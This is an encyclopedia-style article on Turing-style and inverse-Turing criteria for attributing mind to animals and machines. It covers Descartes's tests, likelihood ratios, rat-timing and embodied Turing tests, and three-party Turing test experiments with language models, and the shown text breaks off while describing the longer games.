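# Turing-style and inverse-Turing criteria for attributing mind to animals and machines

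## Two ways of judging whether something has a mind

Investigators cannot observe minds directly, so they usually judge whether an animal or a machine has one by comparing it with something whose case seems clear. They can compare it with a competent adult human and treat similarity as evidence of mind, or compare it with something that almost nobody thinks has a mind, such as a stone, and treat difference as evidence. Philosophers have argued about animals in both ways since at least the seventeenth century, and the arrival of computers extended the question to machines.

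In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) described a frog at the bottom of a vessel of water with a jar upturned over it. When the frog runs short of breath, it swims straight up and meets the glass. It then searches about, swims down, finds the rim and comes up outside. A swimmer who surfaced under a capsized boat would do much the same, and a witness would say without hesitation that the swimmer wanted air and looked for a way to it. If the frog behaves like the swimmer, perhaps it wants air too. Air bubbles in the same water also rise, but they stay lodged under the jar, although a short movement down to the rim would free them. The frog does something that bubbles never do, which also seems a reason to credit it with wanting something.

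Both comparisons favour the frog, but they are different arguments, and four terms help to keep them apart. The frog is the *specimen*, the thing whose mind is in question. Wanting air is the *mental process*, the capacity under test; in other tests it might be remembering, recognising oneself or feeling pain. The swim down and round the rim is the *performance*, what the specimen observably does. The swimmer and the bubble are *reference cases*, things the investigator already takes to have or lack the process.

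Any comparison needs a reference case. Watt (1998), in *Anthropomorphism and common-sense psychology*, names the two that most people would accept. One is oneself, whose mind one knows by introspection, and the other is rocks, which never behave in ways that would indicate a mind. Animals, other people, computers and robots all fall somewhere between. Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, object to this dependence on a reference case because a test that relies on likeness to an intelligent being cannot identify the first intelligent thing, only later ones.

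### The problem of other minds

Investigators have to take their reference cases for granted because they can observe only another being's performance and must infer the mental process behind it. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and it applies to the swimmer as much as to the frog. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) gives a thoroughly sceptical version. A scientist can in principle check a laboratory measurement in person, but nobody can check whether another being has experiences, since that would require being the other being. Physicists can posit superstrings, which nobody sees, because their theory needs them to explain what people do see. Harnad argues that experience is different, because removing it from a complete account of how a body works would change no prediction about that body. In practice, people give the benefit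 of the doubt to anyone who behaves as they do, and Harnad sees no ground for refusing it to a robot that performs equally well.

Kary and Mahner reject the premise because they hold that mental properties are lawfully related to a thing's other properties, as mass and charge are. On their view, a body with a mind must differ from one without a mind in some way that an investigator could probe, if only indirectly, and they would look for the difference inside the brain. They also doubt that people use anything like a test in everyday life, since nobody interrogates the strangers, dogs and birds in the street before attributing minds to them.

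Their dispute with Harnad matters most for feeling. An animal that remembers where the rim is, or changes course when glass blocks its way up, behaves differently as a result, and an investigator can look for that difference. Whether needing air feels like anything to the frog is a further question, and behaviour may be a much poorer guide to it.

### The two criteria and their four outcomes

The *Turing-style criterion* is the rule that performance like a competent adult human's is evidence of the same mental process. It is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its typed answers from a person's. The *inverse-Turing criterion* is the rule that performance unlike that of any mindless thing is evidence of a mental process.

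The change from "the same" process to "a" process matters because only the comparison with a human suggests which process is at work. The swimmer wanted air, so a frog that behaves like the swimmer perhaps wants air as well. If the frog behaves differently from stones and bubbles, that suggests some mental process is at work in it, but not which one.

Each of the two comparisons can come out either way, so a specimen can have any of four combinations of results. The stone in the table stands for mindless things in general.

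| | Unlike the stone | Like the stone |
|---|---|---|
| **Like the human** | A frog finds its way round the rim of a jar, as a trapped swimmer would and a bubble would not. Both criteria give evidence of a mental process. | A doll cries out when a child squeezes it. People in pain cry out, but a doorbell also sounds when someone presses it. Only the Turing-style criterion gives evidence. |
| **Unlike the human** | A dog follows its owner's trail across a field by scent. People do not find one another in this way, and stones do not find anyone. Only the inverse-Turing criterion gives evidence. | A bubble lodges under the jar and stays there. Neither criterion gives evidence. |

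The two criteria agree about the frog and the bubble, so those cases are easy. The doll shows that likeness can mislead, because a toymaker can make a doll cry without making it feel pain. The problem with the dog is the choice of standard, because a human being is a poor model of what a dog does well.

### Errors and the strength of evidence

A verdict can be wrong by finding the process present when it is absent, a *false positive*, or absent when it is present, a *false negative*. Kary and Mahner give an example of each. Their false positive comes from the history of religion, in which countless people have prayed to wooden idols and stone statues and credited them with more than human intelligence. Their false negative is an imaginary computer that thinks but is so shy that it produces no output when interrogated.

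A bare verdict of present or absent hides how good the evidence for it was. The *likelihood ratio* measures that. It is the probability of the performance if the process is present, divided by the probability of the same performance if the process is absent:

likelihood ratio = P(performance, if process present) ÷ P(performance, if process absent)

A ratio of 1 means the performance is equally probable either way, so seeing it should not change anyone's estimate of the odds. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the performance favours the process. To use the ratio, the investigator states the odds on the process before the test and multiplies them by the ratio.

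Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that frogs want air in any sense beyond blind reflex. Suppose also that a frog that wants air would get round the rim 8 times in 10, while a frog with no such process would do so by accident 1 time in 10. The likelihood ratio for an escape is then 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, so one escape raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. If the frog had stayed under the glass, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. An investigator who counts success as evidence that frogs want air must therefore count failure as evidence against it, although the two need not carry equal weight.

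The figure for a frog without the process is usually the harder one to defend. According to James, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escape from under the glass too. Goltz concluded that the hemispheres are not the only seat of a frog's intelligence. Somebody convinced that such a frog wants nothing could instead take the finding as proof that frogs often escape without wanting anything. If they therefore raised the figure from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2 and the final probability from 67% to 33%, even though the frog's behavior was the same.

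Each criterion helps estimate one of the two probabilities in the ratio. Observing humans, who have the process, suggests how probable the performance is when the process is present, and observing stones and bubbles suggests how probable it is when the process is absent. The doll's cry is almost no evidence of pain because a toy with a squeaker cries out every time without feeling any, which makes the two probabilities about equal.

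In these terms, Harnad's scepticism amounts to the claim that the ratio is always 1 for experience. He holds that all possible evidence is just as compatible with a body that merely behaves as if it had a mind. But evidence can be compatible with two hypotheses and still be far more probable on one of them. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that the evidence is equally probable on both, and Kary and Mahner's appeal to lawful connections is a reason to doubt it.

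### Descartes's two tests

The French philosopher René Descartes had already compared humans, animals and automata in 1637, in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method*. He imagined machines that looked like human bodies and copied human actions as far as possible, and gave two ways to tell that they were not real people. The University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* calls these the language test and the action test.

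In setting out his language test, Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, and even words that suit what is happening to it. It might ask what one wants when touched in one place and cry out that one is hurting it when touched in another. A doll that speaks when squeezed is a simple example. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged its words in enough different ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, which even the dullest human being can do.

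In the action test, the investigator looks for breadth of ability. A machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts rather than from understanding. Descartes argues that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

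Descartes then applied the action test to animals. Some animals show more skill than people at certain tasks but none at many others. He argued that if this skill proved they had minds, they would have more mind than any human and would do better at everything. Since they do not, he concluded that nature acts in them through their organs, just as a clock made of wheels and springs keeps time better than a person can.

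Descartes used both reference cases, the dullest people and the clock. He argued that animals have no minds because they resemble the clock, whereas the inverse-Turing criterion makes the same comparison but infers a mind from difference. The step from uneven skill to no mind at all is weak, however, because it works only if mind is one general power that would show itself in every task or in none. If remembering, wanting and reasoning are separate processes, an animal may well have one and lack another, and failing at one task is little evidence about the rest.

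A century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued from likeness to the opposite conclusion from Descartes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he reasoned that animals behave much as people do when associations among ideas move them, so similar associations must be at work in animals. Hume thought this proof "incontestable" that animals have thought and reason. He relied on resemblance in particular cases, whereas Descartes had looked at the range of things animals could do.

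The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that if only thinking things can answer whatever anyone says to them, as Descartes held, then a machine that did so would be evidence that machines can think. Language models now give apt replies to nearly anything a person types, which Descartes was wrongly confident no machine could do. Anyone who still denies that machines think has to reject his other premise and accept that apt replies can come without thought. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) places Turing in the same tradition because he too treated intelligence as something all human beings share. It also cites the critic Fostel's objection that the resulting test is one of humanity, not intelligence.

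### Tests with similar names

Several other tests have names that are easily confused with the inverse-Turing criterion. The best known is Watt's *inverted Turing test*, in which a machine takes the judge's place. The machine passes if it can tell a human from any machine that a human judge would catch, but cannot tell two humans apart, or a human from a machine that would pass Turing's own test. *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, which introduced the idea, presents it as a way to study how observers come to ascribe minds. Watt's thesis adds to the confusion by listing a version of the article as "Naive Psychology and the Inverse Turing Test".

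Rathi, Bergen and Jones ran Watt's test in *Judging the Judges*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, transcripts of conversations with human and machine witnesses and asked it to tell them apart. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 64% for people who had held the conversations themselves and 60% for people who only read the transcripts. GPT-4o judged 92% of the human witnesses to be human, but also 75% of the machines. Its verdict of "human" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, against about 1.8 for the people who had asked the questions. These ratios measure how strongly the verdict indicates that a witness was human, which is a different matter from whether it had a mind.

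A *reverse Turing test* usually means a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters or street photographs that a website uses to keep out automated visitors. The computer is the judge, and the visitor has to prove that they are a person. Khan (2025) uses the label in yet another way in *The Inverse Turing Test*, an essay that starts from the film *Blade Runner* and its test for identifying artificial humans by their lack of empathy.

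In all of these, the human remains the standard, whoever does the judging. The inverse-Turing criterion keeps the investigator as judge but replaces the human with a stone as the standard of comparison. It has no settled name, though the idea appears under other descriptions. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes an approach in which the researcher watches an artificial system as a field biologist watches an animal, and asks whether it seems to be doing things or whether things merely happen to it. Things merely happen to a stone that rolls down a hill, so a researcher who asks this about a robot is in effect comparing it with the stone.

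## Choosing the mental process and the standard of comparison

Before running either comparison, an investigator must choose which mental process to test for and whose performance to use as the standard. Either choice can determine the verdict before the specimen does anything. For example, a blackboard has memory under one definition of the term, and a program that never misspells a word is much more like a good proofreader than like most people.

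### Defining the process

An investigator needs a criterion, an observable sign of an activity, to tell whether a thing is doing it. In Kary and Mahner's example, a substance acts as an acid if it turns litmus paper red. Anyone can use that rule without knowing what acids are, but chemists who define an acid as a substance that gives up protons can also explain why the paper changes colour and devise finer tests. Chemists have also revised the definition, and another version defines an acid as a substance that accepts a pair of electrons. Kary and Mahner conclude that a definition starts out as a hypothesis, and that the best criteria come from definitions that belong to a well-confirmed theory.

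Most behavioural tests for mind lack the kind of theory that chemistry provides for litmus tests. A frog that finds its way round the rim of a jar shows a sign of wanting air, but nobody has a theory of wanting that explains why the behaviour and the wanting should occur together, or when one might occur without the other. This is one reason it is so hard to estimate how often a frog that wants nothing would escape the jar.

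Kary and Mahner apply their method to memory. Their preliminary definition is that a thing remembers a fact if the fact has left an identifiable trace on it, directly or indirectly. "Identifiable" means that some law connects the thing's present state with the fact. Blackboards, metals and computer storage all have memory by this definition, while people have rather poor memory because unrelated events keep altering their memories. A stone scratched by a glacier would presumably qualify too, so an investigator who adopted the definition could no longer use stones as the mindless standard in a test of memory.

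The definition captures something all these cases share, but it specifies no mechanism, so studying chalk marks would teach a psychologist nothing about how people remember. Kary and Mahner leave open whether to keep the definition as the core of a fuller one or to rename the concept "information" and reserve "memory" for something closer to what brains do. An investigator could also narrow the definition by requiring that the thing later use the trace to guide its own behaviour. That would exclude the blackboard and the stone but still admit a chess program that looks up old games before choosing a move.

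### Tasks and activities

The trace definition has this problem because it describes what memory accomplishes but not how. Kary and Mahner distinguish a thing's activities, which are its own changes of state, from its roles, which are its effects on other things in some larger process. A task is a role that somebody designed the thing to have. Burning fuel and turning the crankshaft are activities of a car engine, and driving the wheels is one of its tasks. The engine also contributes to acid rain, a role that nobody designed. A wooden chair has almost no activities, but it has the task of holding a person up, which a sturdy crate could also do.

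Performance is good evidence that a thing can do a task, whatever process it uses. An abacus, for example, helps with sums that a person might otherwise do by thinking. Kary and Mahner hold, however, that thinking as a whole is an activity rather than a task. People can treat memory as a task because it serves thinking, and they have used memory aids for thousands of years. But unless one believes in an immaterial mind, thinking serves no larger mental process, so in their view nobody can define it by what it contributes to one. The only known examples of thinking occur in the brains of higher vertebrates and perhaps a few other animals, such as octopuses. Kary and Mahner therefore want to define thinking by what those brains do.

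They compare thinking with digestion. A computer that runs a perfect model of digestion breaks down no food, because the necessary chemical reactions never take place. By the same reasoning, a computer that modelled everything a person would ever say or do would not be thinking. They conclude that making a thinking thing requires making a working brain. If they are right, performance like a human's could still support the claim that a frog thinks, since a frog has a brain, but it would be very weak evidence that a computer does.

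Functionalists disagree. They define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is, very roughly, the state that injury causes and that makes its owner wince and want it to stop. Anything with such a state is in pain, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975, in a line that Kary and Mahner quote, "We could be made out of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter." Putnam later gave up the position, though many others still hold it.

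A functionalist can object that the comparison with digestion assumes what it sets out to prove. Kary and Mahner cite McMullin's version of this objection, which answers the similar argument that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. McMullin says that argument works only for someone who already accepts that minds are like rainstorms and unlike computations. A simulated adding machine really does produce sums, so the dispute is about whether thinking is more like digesting or more like adding. Kary and Mahner point to evidence that learning involves the growth of nerve cells and that schizophrenia involves the chemistry of the synapse, and they infer that such processes are part of thought. But a functionalist can accept this evidence as an account of how brains happen to carry out thinking, just as feathers are part of how birds fly although bats fly without them.

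They also complain that it is circular to define mental states by their relations to other mental states. This objection seems weaker, because functionalists also define mental states by their relations to what happens to the specimen and what it does, both of which an investigator can observe. Because the definitions depend on one another, however, one isolated performance is little evidence of a mental state. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, reads Turing's criterion as a demand for "total functional equivalence and indistinguishability", with partial "toy" tests at the lowest level of a hierarchy.

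An investigator can often avoid choosing between functionalism and Kary and Mahner's view. Both camps could accept the same experiment as showing whether a rat can time an interval of 30 seconds, because that question is about a task. But to decide whether a machine feels pain, a functionalist would want to know what role its internal states play, while Kary and Mahner would want to know whether it has a brain.

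### Which human is the standard?

For the Turing-style criterion, the investigator also has to say which competent adult human the specimen should resemble. *Normality and the Turing Test* argues that Turing had an average person in mind. In 1943 he told colleagues at Bell Laboratories that he wanted to build "just a mediocre brain", like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, rather than a powerful one.

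The paper's main example is spelling. Only about 11% of essays that native English speakers wrote for two standardised tests contained no spelling mistakes. The paper contrasts this average behaviour with "smart" behaviour, which it treats as both exceptional and correct. It helps to separate exceptional from correct, because even an expert speller slips when tired or distracted, and only an idealised adult never does. The table compares two imaginary programs with each standard over a long run of essays.

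| Standard | Program that never misspells | Program that misspells as often as most people |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Unlike: too accurate | Like |
| Expert, such as a proofreader | Nearly alike, until the expert slips | Unlike: too many mistakes |
| Idealised adult | Like | Unlike: any mistake is a difference |

Real people can also fail by the average standard. At a public Turing test in Boston in 1991, judges repeatedly mistook a human participant for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Researchers who ran later contests advised human participants not to show how much they knew or volunteer extra information. Participants who follow such advice imitate what they think a judge expects of a person, so a machine that matches them is matching a stereotype.

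The right standard depends on the process under test. An expert or ideal speller is a sensible standard for testing whether a program can spell, because mistakes count against that ability. The average adult matters more if the question is whether the program spells the way people do. Correct spelling is then poor evidence, since a program that looks up every word in a dictionary would also spell correctly. Such a program is much less likely than a person spelling by sound to write "definately", so that mistake has a higher likelihood ratio.

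This holds only if nobody has added the mistakes on purpose. In a BBC discussion in 1952, Turing allowed that a machine might misspell words to seem more human. *Normality and the Turing Test* argues that ChatGPT and similar models are unlikely to keep passing as human, because their developers have more use for correct behaviour than for average behaviour. But the paper grants that developers could train the same models to make ordinary human mistakes.

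Using an "average" as the standard also requires choosing a population. Psychologists have drawn most of their subjects from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and a standard based on those subjects may not apply well to other people. The paper illustrates the problem with an online discussion of what to ask a suspected machine. One user proposed a remark about September 11th, which a human would supposedly understand, but another guessed that 70% of the people on Earth would not understand it.

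In an older, medical sense of "normal", a normal heart pumps blood as it should, whether or not most hearts do. "Competent" in the Turing-style criterion seems closer to this sense. Competent rememberers are people whose memory works properly, including those who remember far more than average.

### Standards from other species

No human is a very useful standard of comparison for a dog that follows a trail by scent or a beaver that builds a dam. Researchers who build models of animals have therefore taken their standards from the animals themselves.

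In *A Turing Test for Computational and Associative Theories of Learning* (2001), Russell Church, a psychologist at Brown University, proposed having a judge try to tell an animal's responses from those simulated by a theory of learning. The theory must be precise enough to run as a computer program, and theorists must state which experimental procedures it covers. The tester then samples from those procedures and from the possible measures of response, and uses an objective method to determine how hard it is to tell the model from the animal.

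Church and Guilhardi (2005), in *A Turing test of a timing theory*, ran the test with 12 rats. A light, a noise or a clicker signalled that food would become available after 30, 60 or 120 seconds, and each rat received a pellet the first time it put its head into the food cup after that. Rats in such experiments mostly wait, then check the cup repeatedly towards the end of the interval. The theory under test was Packet theory, in which a simulated rat keeps a running memory of how long remains until food. Once the remaining time falls below a threshold that varies from trial to trial, it begins checking the cup in bursts that average five head entries.

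On each of the usual measures, the theory accounted for at least 97% of the variance in the averaged data. These measures were how often the rats responded, when in the interval they responded and how closely their responses followed one another. The Turing test was harder because it used single trials. A program took one trial from a rat and one from the model, and judged which was more like a second trial from the model. If the theory were perfect, the program would be right half the time. It was right 60% of the time, a small but reliable excess, and was right more often at the longer intervals. A model can evidently match the rats' average behavior very closely without quite matching their behavior on individual trials.

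Even a score of exactly 50% could result from errors that cancel out. The sample for comparison always comes from the model, so a model that varied too much from trial to trial would lower the score, which could offset another error that raised it. A good score would also be stronger evidence for some processes than for others. Timing an interval is a task, so a computer that matched the rats could reasonably count as timing it, but the match would not show that the computer expects food.

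Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to whole animals in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. An artificial animal, whether a robot or a simulation, passes their *embodied Turing test* if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam as real beavers do, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They wanted to shift attention from language and games to the skills of moving and handling objects that animals have inherited from more than 500 million years of evolution. They wrote that no AI system was close to passing at the time.

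Virtual rats have since come closer in one respect, their gait. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes a simulated rat trained on one hour of recordings of real movement and then rewarded for moving at set speeds. It developed gaits like a rat's walk, trot and gallop, although the recordings contained no trotting or galloping. On 18 measures of gait, it differed from real rats by an average of about 0.6 standard deviations when walking, 1.2 when trotting and 1.9 when galloping. The simulated rat is still effectively blind and deaf, so a test of the whole animal remains a long way off.

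The same experiment shows that the verdict can depend on which performance is measured. A second simulated rat, which had no recordings to learn from, also reached the target speeds, but its gaits differed from those of real rats by between 3 and 11 standard deviations. An investigator who measured only speed would have found both simulations ratlike. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar discrepancy in Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well. But when it makes a series of choices itself and the rewarded option changes partway through, it tends to keep repeating its old choice, whereas people notice the change and switch.

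In these studies the researchers chose the measurements, whereas *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) uses the responses of live animals as the measure. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to develop ways for a robotic fish to probe other fish, a role roughly like that of Turing's interrogator. They then compared how live and simulated fish responded to the robot, and ranked the models by how closely the two agreed.

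The test also needs a threshold for how close a match must be. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much individual animals differ from one another and how much the model differs from each of them. The model passes if the second difference is no larger than the first. They would apply this rule to brain activity as well as behaviour, since two systems can behave alike while working very differently inside. One weakness is that a model passes when a statistical test finds no extra difference, and a test on only a few animals can easily miss a real one. But the rule compares the model with a range of individuals instead of an average, which would also help when the standard is human. The woman who knew her Shakespeare would probably pass if the comparison group included a few other enthusiasts.

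Comparing a machine with an animal cannot show whether the animal itself has the mental process in question. An artificial beaver that matched real beavers perfectly might well share whatever process lies behind their dam-building, but that process could be planning or a set of fixed responses to the sound of running water. Animal standards therefore work best for processes that hardly anyone disputes, such as keeping balance or learning when food will come.

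### A checklist before the test

An investigator can avoid many of these difficulties by writing down four things in advance. The examples are for the frog under the jar.

- **The process**, defined narrowly enough to exclude things that plainly lack it. Here it is wanting air, in the sense of a state that keeps the frog changing course until it can breathe.
- **The performance** that will count as a sign of the process. The frog reaches the surface by way of the rim when the glass blocks the direct route.
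- **The reference case**, including which individuals and how much variation among them. For the Turing-style comparison, these are ordinary adults who have surfaced under a capsized boat, with no trained divers among them. For the inverse comparison, they are air bubbles in the same water.
- **The result that would count against the attribution.** The frog swims down and round the rim just as often when it has plenty of air.

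## Comparing a machine with a competent adult human

The best-known way of comparing a machine with a human being began as a party game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) first described the game with only human players, then replaced one of the players with a machine.

### Turing's imitation game

The players are a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex.

1. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
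2. The interrogator puts questions to both of them, and they reply in type, ideally over a teleprinter.
3. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.
4. The interrogator says which of X and Y is the man and which is the woman.
5. A machine takes over the man's part, and the players go through the same steps again.

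Turing asked whether interrogators would decide wrongly as often with the machine as with the man. He did not make entirely clear whom the machine should imitate. At first the machine replaces only the man, so it may be meant to pretend to be a woman, but later in the article a man takes the woman's part. Most people who run the test now have a machine and a human each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

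The wall and the typing hide the players' bodies and voices because Turing wanted to separate intellectual from physical capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may therefore boast about their strength or looks, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration.

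The interrogator in Turing's test can ask about almost any subject, so a machine has to hide what it does better than people as well as what it does worse. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it "never could write poetry". It solves a chess problem in 15 seconds. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for about half a minute and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing does not remark on the error, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetical mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

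### What Turing thought success would show

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and offered the game as a replacement, yet he also called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives three interpretations. On a behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, so a machine that plays well thinks by definition. On an inductive reading, playing well is evidence that the machine reproduces the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On a "response-dependence" reading, a machine thinks if people who play the game with it react to it as a thinking thing. The Turing-style criterion follows the inductive reading, the only one on which a machine could play well and still not think.

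Turing did not think that failing the test showed much. He granted that a machine might lose because it thought so differently from a person, and called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Invented figures show how a pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that 1 in 10 thinking machines could pass, since most would think too strangely, and that 1 in 1,000 unthinking machines could. A pass would then multiply the odds that a machine thinks by 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100, while a failure would multiply them by 0.9 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.9. The strength of a pass depends mostly on the assumption that unthinking machines would rarely pass, which Turing's critics dispute.

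The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine could not be equated with a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that anyone who demands this must also doubt other people's minds, whereas people usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already use a version of the game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it like a parrot. In his imaginary examination, the examiner asks a sonnet-writer why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The sonnet-writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the sonnet-writer cannot rely for long on a rehearsed speech.

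### Rival ways of scoring the game

Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, which suggests a pass mark. If they correctly identify the man in 60% of games, a machine passes when they correctly identify it in no more than 60%.

Many testers have taken their pass mark from Turing's prediction, elsewhere in the article, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the University of Reading announced on this basis that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) object in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that Turing was forecasting progress, not setting a pass mark. Turing's wording supports them, since he presents the figure as a belief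 about what programmers would achieve by the end of the century.

A third rule sets the mark at chance. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than they would by tossing a coin.

Temtsin and colleagues ran each of Turing's two games 37 times, with no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the man in 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman, or 43%. When GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, played against a human, 97% of interrogators identified the computer, so the model failed by every rule. The games between a man and a woman lasted 24 minutes on average, compared with 14 for those with the computer, which suggests that interrogators found the man-woman games harder. With so few games, 43% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so the researchers suggest that later testers could skip the man-woman game and use 50% as the benchmark.

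The chance rule makes less sense in a two-player version that Turing described in 1952, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. In one such test, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Interrogators could call every player human or every player a machine, so a 50% rate would not have meant that GPT-4 did as well as humans. In the three-player game, they must label one player human and the other a machine, so the two players' rates add up to 100%, and a machine that wins half the time has done as well as the people it played against.

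### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The largest of these three-player experiments, reported by Jones and Bergen (2026) in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, produced a very different result. It included two studies with a five-minute limit and a third with a 15-minute limit. The five-minute results first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and the full paper followed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

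For the five-minute studies, the researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit, and 158 paid participants through the research website Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine in side-by-side windows, and wrote the first message in each. Nobody could send more than one message at a time, and the machines' replies arrived after a delay based on message length. When the time was up, the interrogator chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which typically contained eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

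The researchers preregistered the studies, putting their hypotheses on public record in advance. This stops researchers from choosing among several possible pass marks after they have seen the scores. The main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance against two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, when each was given a *persona prompt*, which told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen the prompt and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models.

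They also ran both models with a plainer prompt, in which they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included recent news and the instructions that human participants received. GPT-4o played only with this prompt. The last system was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. If interrogators could not tell even ELIZA from a person, a score of 50% for a better system would show only that they were guessing or not paying attention.

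The table gives the results for both time limits and combines the two groups of participants in the five-minute studies. A win means the interrogator took the machine for the human. The last column gives the range in which the number of wins would fall about 95% of the time if interrogators were guessing.

| Machine | Wins | Games | Win rate | Range from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five minutes** | | | | |
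| GPT-4.5, persona | 185 | 254 | 72.8% | 111–143 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 139 | 247 | 56.3% | 108–139 |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 47 | 123 | 38.2% | 50–73 |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 50 | 141 | 35.5% | 59–82 |
| ELIZA | 31 | 133 | 23.3% | 55–78 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 27 | 125 | 21.6% | 51–74 |
| **Fifteen minutes** | | | | |
| GPT-5, persona | 89 | 150 | 59.3% | 63–87 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 84 | 151 | 55.6% | 63–88 |
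| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 16.8% | 38–57 |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass by the chance rule with the persona, and by the 70% rule even without it. ELIZA and GPT-4o fail by both. Interrogators were wrong 57% of the time in the New Zealand games between a man and a woman. If that rate is the threshold, GPT-4.5 with the persona passes easily and LLaMa falls just short. LLaMa's shortfall means very little, because the threshold comes from 37 games.

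### Telling a win rate from luck

The ranges in the table come from a simple calculation. If interrogators guess, each game is like the toss of a coin, and the number of wins in n games has an average of n ÷ 2 and a standard deviation of √n ÷ 2. About 95% of the time, the total lies within two standard deviations of the average:

n ÷ 2 ± √n

GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona. If the interrogators had been guessing, it would usually have won between 111 and 143 games, which is within two standard deviations (about 16 games) of the expected 127. It won 185, more than seven standard deviations above the expected number, which rules out luck for all practical purposes. This calculation assumes that the games were independent. That is roughly right because no interrogator in the five-minute studies met the same system twice, although the same person could be the human witness in several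 of a system's games.

LLaMa's 139 wins are right at the edge of the range expected from guessing, but the two groups differed. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games (45%) with the undergraduates, which is well within the range for guessing, and 90 of 139 (65%) with the Prolific workers, which is well above it. With the plain prompt, the models also did better among the Prolific workers, who took GPT-4.5 for the human in 42% of games and LLaMa in 47%, neither clearly different from half. The undergraduates did so in only 28% and 26%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have had an advantage because they could ask one another about campus lunch spots and the latest slang.

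A win rate inside the range does not prove that the machine and the human are equally convincing. With 100 games, the range runs from 40 to 60 wins. A machine with a true win rate of 45% would fall outside it only about one time in seven, so an experiment of this size would usually miss the difference. The ELIZA results show only that these interrogators could detect a large gap. GPT-4.5's result avoids this problem because it clearly differs from chance, though in an unexpected direction.

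### Longer games

Five minutes is a short time to get to know someone, and Turing mentioned that limit only in his prediction. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a preregistered third study in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. They analysed 396 games by 205 Prolific workers, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages per game as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

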